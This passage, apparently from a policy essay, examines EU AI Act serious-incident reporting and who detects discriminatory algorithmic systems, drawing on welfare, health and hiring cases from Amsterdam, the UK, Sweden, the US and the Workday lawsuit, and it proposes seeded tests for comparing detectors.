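This is encouraging evidence that a company may report when its legal duty is unclear, but only weak evidence that one would report discrimination. The intrusion was a distinct event, affected a company with its own technical staff, and received worldwide news coverage. A provider whose hiring tool mishandles maternity leave faces no such pressure, because the women it harms don't know about one another.

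The reporting form for these models is more relevant. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the form covers rights infringements, which providers must report within 15 days. Providers can group similar incidents, and a report doesn't count as an admission of wrongdoing. The final guidance on high-risk systems could easily adopt these last two features. A provider could then describe 40 rejections with the same cause in a single report, without conceding that any of them was unlawful.

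Model providers might notice some violations before anyone else. If 500 hiring tools use a model that marks down applicants for career breaks, complaints from a few of the tools' makers could show that the model is the cause. But a model provider rarely sees whom an employer hired, so it depends on the tools' makers for that information.

### What would settle the dispute

The Commission could settle the practical question for most companies by publishing final guidance before December 2027, when the duties begin to matter for hiring, credit and welfare tools. The guidance should make clear that an incident can result from a system's intended design, and that an infringement can qualify because of either its severity or its scale. For anything below that threshold, the Commission could use its monitoring template, due in September 2027, to encourage providers to log cases and report trends.

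A binding answer will take longer because the Court of Justice would need a case, most likely one in which an authority had penalised a provider for not reporting a small infringement. If the Court adopted the literal reading, providers that had followed the narrower guidance would have been breaking the law. Parliament and the Council could avoid this by amending point (c) to add the word "serious" or to name the small cases that providers should report in summary form.

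A trial could show which rule finds more violations, which neither a judgment nor an amendment would do. Several countries could invite providers and deployers to report every suspected infringement for a year. They could group their reports and would not have to admit wrongdoing. The countries could then record how many hours officials spent on the reports and count the violations that came to light only because somebody had combined small reports. The Commission would be right to keep a high threshold if 10,000 reports and 20,000 hours of work revealed one fault that the large-scale reports had missed, but the threshold would be hard to defend if they revealed 50.

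## Who found past violations, and how long it took

A trial of different reporting rules would take at least a year, but a few past cases are documented well enough to compare who noticed the problem and how long it took. The table covers five of them. Detection delay is the time from the start of a problem until someone able to act on it discovers it. In most of these cases nobody recorded when the problem started, so the figures marked "at most" count from the date the system came into use.

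| System | Bias check before use | Who first found a disparity | Detection delay | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model, Smart Check | Passed, after an adjustment | The city, from a live pilot | At most six months | The city shelved it |
| UK model for Universal Credit advances | No published result | The welfare department, from its own case data | At most three years | The department kept it and promised to retrain it |
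| Swedish model for parental-allowance fraud | None known | A government inspectorate, from data on past investigations | At most five years | The agency rejected the finding and withdrew the model seven years later |
| US health-care algorithm | None known | University researchers, from hospital records | At least four years | The developer worked with the researchers on a fix |
| Workday's hiring software | Not established | A rejected applicant, who alleges discrimination | Unknown | The lawsuit continues |

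No court or authority appears to have ruled that any of these systems violated anyone's rights. In the first four cases somebody measured a disparity, and the fifth is still an allegation. All five systems predate the AI Act's high-risk rules, so none had to go through a conformity assessment.

Only Smart Check clearly passed a bias audit and then went wrong. The UK department analysed its model's fairness while using it and reported no "immediate concerns". The legal charity Public Law Project complained in *DWP's annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* that the department hadn't published the results. Rotterdam told the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare fraud model flagged vulnerable groups too often, and France's social security agency, CNAF, confirmed that it had never audited its own model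 for bias. Much of the record therefore concerns systems that nobody had tested for bias, and it contains little direct evidence about how often a good audit goes out of date.

### How Amsterdam caught its own model

Amsterdam's Smart Check algorithm selected welfare applications for investigation. It scored each applicant on 15 features, which did not include gender, nationality or ethnic background (Lighthouse Reports, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*). The city first tried it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and staff reinvestigated the flagged ones with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely than Dutch citizens to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one.

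The city then changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less among cases that had deserved investigation, and did the opposite among cases that hadn't. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. The City of Amsterdam used its entry in the Dutch register of government algorithms to list the bias analysis as one of the pilot's advantages.

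From June to August 2023 the model screened all incoming applications, this time with real consequences. It now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. In late November the city announced that it was shelving the project.

The city could find this quickly because it had both built and used the model. It could match every score with what an investigator later found and break down the results by sex, age, citizenship and parenthood. It had also decided beforehand to compare the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged.

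Stopping was also unusually easy. The city had hoped for fewer investigations and a higher success rate, but the pilot mostly produced more investigations, with a success rate close to the old procedure's. Nobody can tell whether the city would have given up a biased model that saved money. The city also knew outsiders were watching, because Lighthouse Reports had asked for the code and documents in January 2023, five months before the pilot, and the city had handed them over.

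The pilot didn't establish why the model's bias changed direction. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while the old procedure flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. That mismatch may explain why the model flagged too many people, but it doesn't explain the change in bias. The pilot also didn't establish whether the 22% gap was worse than before. Caseworkers had also wrongly investigated women more often than men, but the city couldn't compare them with the model over the same months because the model had completely replaced the old screening. Leaving a random tenth of the applications with caseworkers would have allowed that comparison.

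### Findings that changed little for years

In Sweden, more of the delay came after the problem was found than before. The Swedish Social Insurance Agency had used machine learning since 2013 to select people for fraud investigations, including parents who claimed an allowance for staying home with a sick child. In 2018 an independent inspectorate, the ISF, concluded that the model "in its current design does not pass for equal treatment". The agency rejected the finding, questioned the inspectorate's method and continued to use the model.

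The inspectorate's data covered 6,129 people whom the agency investigated in 2017. The model had selected 5,082 of them, and the agency had drawn the other 1,047 at random. The random sample showed how often each group made mistakes, whether or not the model suspected them. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* used the data to show that women made no more mistakes than men but were over 1.5 times as likely to be selected. Among people who had made no mistakes, women were over 1.7 times as likely as men to be flagged. For people with a foreign background, the ratio was 2.4.

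An agency that wants to dispute such a finding can usually choose another measure. The Swedish model's flags were right 1.2 times as often for people with a foreign background as for people with a Swedish one, so by that measure it treated the Swedish group worse. Similarly, Amsterdam's original model wrongly flagged a larger share of non-Dutch applicants, but 39.6% of its flags on Dutch applicants were wrong, compared with 33.3% of its flags on non-Dutch applicants. If people in two groups actually make mistakes at different rates, an imperfect model generally can't equalise both measures. The Swedish finding on women is harder to dismiss because they fared worse on both.

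The Swedish agency later designed its own fairness test, though it isn't clear whether it ever used it. In the first step, a group fails only if its share among the people selected is double or half its share in a random sample, or differs from it by more than 30 percentage points. If women are half of all applicants, the model could select nearly four times as many women as men and still pass. Lighthouse Reports applied the whole procedure to the 2017 data and found that the model would have needed no adjustment. The inspectorate and the agency could therefore have audited the same model on the same data and reached opposite conclusions.

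Since 2021–22, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a model to flag suspicious requests for advances from people waiting for their first Universal Credit benefit payment. By 2024 it was analysing the model's fairness every week, according to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*. The department's own analysis in February 2024 found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The public learned of this analysis only because the Public Law Project requested it under freedom of information rules, as Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports. After criticism from Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, the department committed to publishing such analyses.

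The first published assessment, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), covers the year to March 2025. The model referred non-UK nationals to a caseworker 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, and caseworkers turned down about the same share of referred requests from both groups. Non-UK nationals with legitimate requests therefore faced at least twice as many unnecessary checks per application. Claimants aged 55 to 65 were 2.8 times as likely to be referred as those aged 35 to 44, but their referrals were 58% as likely to be correct. Seventeen months after the internal analysis, DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns" about discrimination and decided to retrain the model and keep using it.

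Some of DWP's monitoring is better than most. DWP sends caseworkers a random sample of requests that the model rated as low-risk along with the ones it flagged, and doesn't tell them which are which. This helps DWP find fraud that the model misses, and makes caseworkers less likely to defer to the model. A wrong referral also did fairly little harm, since it typically delayed payment by one day.

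DWP's interpretation of the results is less convincing. It regards an outcome as good if a group's referral rate and its share of correct referrals are both higher or both lower than the comparison group's. Couples passed this test because they were referred 0.83 times as often as single claimants, and their referrals were correct 0.24 times as often. If the model referred 100 of every 1,000 single claimants and half of those referrals were correct, it would refer 83 of every 1,000 couples, and only about ten of those referrals would be correct. DWP would record this as a good outcome even though the model would cause 73 unnecessary checks per 1,000 couples, compared with 50 per 1,000 single claimants.

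Age was also the only legally protected characteristic DWP could test. Fewer than 70% of the referred claimants had answered its voluntary equality questions, so it did not use the answers on ethnicity or disability. An agency can therefore monitor its system every week and still have no results for the groups most at risk.

### What outsiders needed

Outsiders may be able to make a finding that an agency is unwilling to act on. Lighthouse Reports asked the Social Insurance Agency for information about its algorithms in October 2021, and the agency refused and kept refusing for three years. The journalists then found an old report by the inspectorate and requested the data behind it. The inspectorate released the same dataset the agency had withheld, and the journalists published their findings in November 2024.

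In June 2025 Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry. Its letter to the agency, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), cites the journalists' article as one reason for the inquiry. The agency replied in September that it had stopped using the model a little over a month earlier, which was seven years after the inspectorate's finding and about eight months after the article.

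The agency told Computer Weekly that it had suspended the model to assess whether it complied with the AI Act (*Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model*), so the inquiry may not have been the only cause. The agency also had new data from employers to check claims against. In November IMY closed the case because the processing had ended. Its two-page decision, *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), doesn't address whether the model had been lawful, so parents whom the model wrongly flagged during those 12 years have no ruling to rely on if they want compensation.

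A rights body that sees secret evidence can reassure the public without giving it much to check. The UK's Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens after Brexit, looked into DWP's model after hearing concerns from stakeholders and reading independent research, and closed the case in August 2026. According to the IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), DWP showed the IMA classified information, which satisfied it that nationality, "or similar", wasn't a risk factor in the model.

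This is only partly reassuring, because Smart Check didn't use nationality either, and its first version still wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often. The IMA discussed the published fairness assessment with DWP and may have seen a good explanation for the 2.27 ratio, but outsiders can't tell whether it did.

Researchers were able to detect racial bias in a commercial US health-care algorithm because they had outcome data that the algorithm didn't use. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined the algorithm, which health systems used to choose patients for extra help. At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. The algorithm predicted the cost of care, and because access to care was unequal, less was spent on Black patients than on white patients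 with the same needs. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The fault was in the choice to predict costs, so it was there from the start. An audit of how accurately the algorithm predicted costs might have found nothing wrong. The researchers found the fault because they could measure illness directly from a hospital's records, which covered patients from 2013 to 2015. The disparity therefore existed for at least about four years before they published. A single patient could not have seen the disparity, because she knew neither her own score nor how sick other patients with that score were.

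The case against Workday is the only one in the table that began with an affected person. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who says he has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software and says that all of them rejected him, according to Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*. Most rejected applicants see only one employer's decision, but Mobley saw many and noticed that the employers had the same supplier. This pattern was enough for a lawsuit, but it doesn't prove discrimination, because people also get rejected repeatedly for other reasons.

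Mobley sued Workday in February 2023. The court held that Workday wasn't an employment agency but could plausibly be an agent of the employers, as Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains. In May 2025 the court let him notify other applicants aged 40 or over so that they could join the age claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that he had only a "low bar" to meet at that stage.

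The case may still end without anyone finding out whether the software discriminates. In January 2026, Workday argued that federal age law doesn't let job applicants sue over a policy that is neutral on its face but disadvantages older people, HR Dive reports. Two federal appeals courts have taken that view. In June, the judge allowed claims under California law to go forward, according to People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed* (2026). By then, more than three years after Mobley sued, the court had made no finding on whether the software discriminates. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over data it would never have given a rejected applicant, but it's a slow way to detect a fault.

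### How each view fares

Amsterdam's experience supports the case for the provider, and DWP's supports it on detection alone. Both bodies had the decisions, the outcomes and staff who could analyse them. However, both were public bodies using their own models, so neither example tests the harder situation in which a vendor has to get the data from its customers.

No commercial auditor found any of the four measured disparities. The Swedish inspectorate came closest to being an independent auditor, since it didn't depend on the agency for business and had access to its data. It was right about the disparity at least six years before the journalists were, but the agency could ignore the inspectorate. New York's published audits disclosed some low selection ratios, but they rarely show when a disparity began or what the employer did about it.

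Affected people weren't the first to discover any of the four measured disparities. But outside pressure still seems to have mattered in Sweden and the UK, where journalists and campaigners publicized findings that officials already had. Judging the three views by speed of discovery alone would miss this. In 2018, the Swedish agency needed a reason to act on what the inspectorate had told it, rather than a better detector.

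### What the known cases leave out

These five cases are a selected sample, so they can't show how often each group finds violations. There is no public record of disparities that nobody has noticed, or of those that a provider found in its hiring tool and quietly corrected. Three of the five cases involve public agencies, partly because freedom of information laws apply to agencies and not to private vendors.

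The sample may make open organisations look worse than secretive ones. Lighthouse Reports contacted dozens of cities and chose Rotterdam as its main case because only Rotterdam was willing to share its code (Lighthouse Reports, 2023). A city that refuses to answer is much less likely to appear in a list of biased systems.

Public databases of AI incidents have a similar bias. The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers who submit and edit reports, mostly from the press, and the OECD's incident monitor automatically searches news articles. An entry usually shows who published a story, not necessarily who first noticed the problem. The Swedish model, for example, could be listed as something journalists discovered in 2024, although the inspectorate had reported the disparity in 2018.

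A database built from news reports can overstate the share of faults that journalists find. Suppose providers find 60 discriminatory faults in a year and journalists find ten. The press covers all ten of the journalists' findings but only two of the providers', because the providers repair the other 58 quietly. Journalists would then account for 83% of the 12 cases in the database, though they found only 14% of all the faults. Such a database is useful for learning how systems go wrong, but anyone who used it to compare the three views would mostly be measuring what newspapers cover. It also favours dramatic cases, because a three-point gap in shortlisting is much less likely to make the news than something like the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, in which an algorithm played a leading role. Officials falsely accused tens of thousands of families of fraud, and the government resigned, according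 to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*.

The best evidence on undiscovered discrimination comes from an audit of government decisions, most of which don't involve AI. The Swedish National Audit Office's *Ethnic discrimination* (2026) examined how seven agencies, including the police and the Social Insurance Agency, guard against ethnic discrimination. It found that the agencies mostly react to complaints, and that no complaint to the Equality Ombudsman about ethnic discrimination in their decisions had led to consequences for them.

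The full Swedish text, Riksrevisionen's *Etnisk diskriminering* (2026), reports that the seven agencies could name only two proven cases of discrimination from 2015 to 2025. In 2024 Swedish Customs carried out almost 100,000 physical checks and handled 12 cases in which someone alleged discrimination based on ethnicity or age. These low figures don't show that discrimination is rare, because the agencies hardly ever compare outcomes between groups. A representative of one agency said a quality reviewer would notice only by chance if decisions differed between people with Swedish and foreign names.

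One agency that did look for discrimination was the Social Insurance Agency, where colleagues listened to one another's calls and discussed how they handled cases. The agency found that caseworkers tended to assume that people with foreign-sounding names spoke poor Swedish, and therefore to write to them instead of phoning, which could make their cases take longer. Applicants are unlikely to complain about this, because those who get a letter don't know that others got a call. In its reply to the audit, the Swedish government (Regeringen) agreed that weak preventive work creates a tangible risk that discrimination goes undetected, and told the Equality Ombudsman to help agencies look for it.

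### Tests that could decide between the views

A seeded test would give a fairer comparison than past cases, because the organisers would know the right answer. They would add a known disparity to test data and measure how long each group took to find it. Airport security already tests X-ray operators this way. Software occasionally adds a fake weapon to the image of a real bag and records whether the operator spots it.

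For a welfare-fraud tool, the organisers could copy two years of past decisions and choose a random month after which the tool flags 13% of a minority instead of 10%. They would leave some copies unchanged, so that a team couldn't score well by raising the alarm every time. Each team would then receive what it would normally see:

- The provider gets monthly totals from each welfare office, and can rerun the model.
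- The auditor gets a year of records at a time, along with the provider's documentation.
- The equality body gets a handful of complaints, and can request documents and a test through the market surveillance authority.

The organisers would record how long each team took to find a fault, any false alarms it raised and whether it identified the cause. They should also plant different kinds of faults. The provider would probably be quickest to find a bad update. An equality body might be better at finding an office that never lets claimants respond, because that fault produces no gap between groups. If one type of team found every kind of fault fastest, the case for using the others would be much weaker.

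Complaints are the hardest part to simulate because nobody knows how many people would complain about a three-point gap. The organisers would have to try several rates, including zero. Staff who know about a test may be unusually alert. To avoid this, the organisers could agree the test with senior managers and insert the altered data into the ordinary monitoring feed without telling the analysts, as long as the altered records never affected a real claimant.

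Overlapping searches could help estimate how many violations no one has found. Suppose an auditor and an equality body separately examine the same 200 hiring tools. The auditor finds 20 violations and the equality body finds 15, including five that the auditor also found. The auditor found a third of the violations the equality body found, so it probably found about a third of all violations, which suggests a total of around 60. Together they found 30, so about 30 remain. The estimate would be too low if both searches tended to miss the same violations, such as those affecting groups too small to test.

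Neither method would show whether an organisation acts on what it finds. Authorities could show this by publishing four dates for every confirmed violation: when it began, when somebody first had evidence of it, when the provider or deployer accepted the finding, and when the harm stopped. In the Swedish case, seven years passed between the first evidence and the end of the harm.
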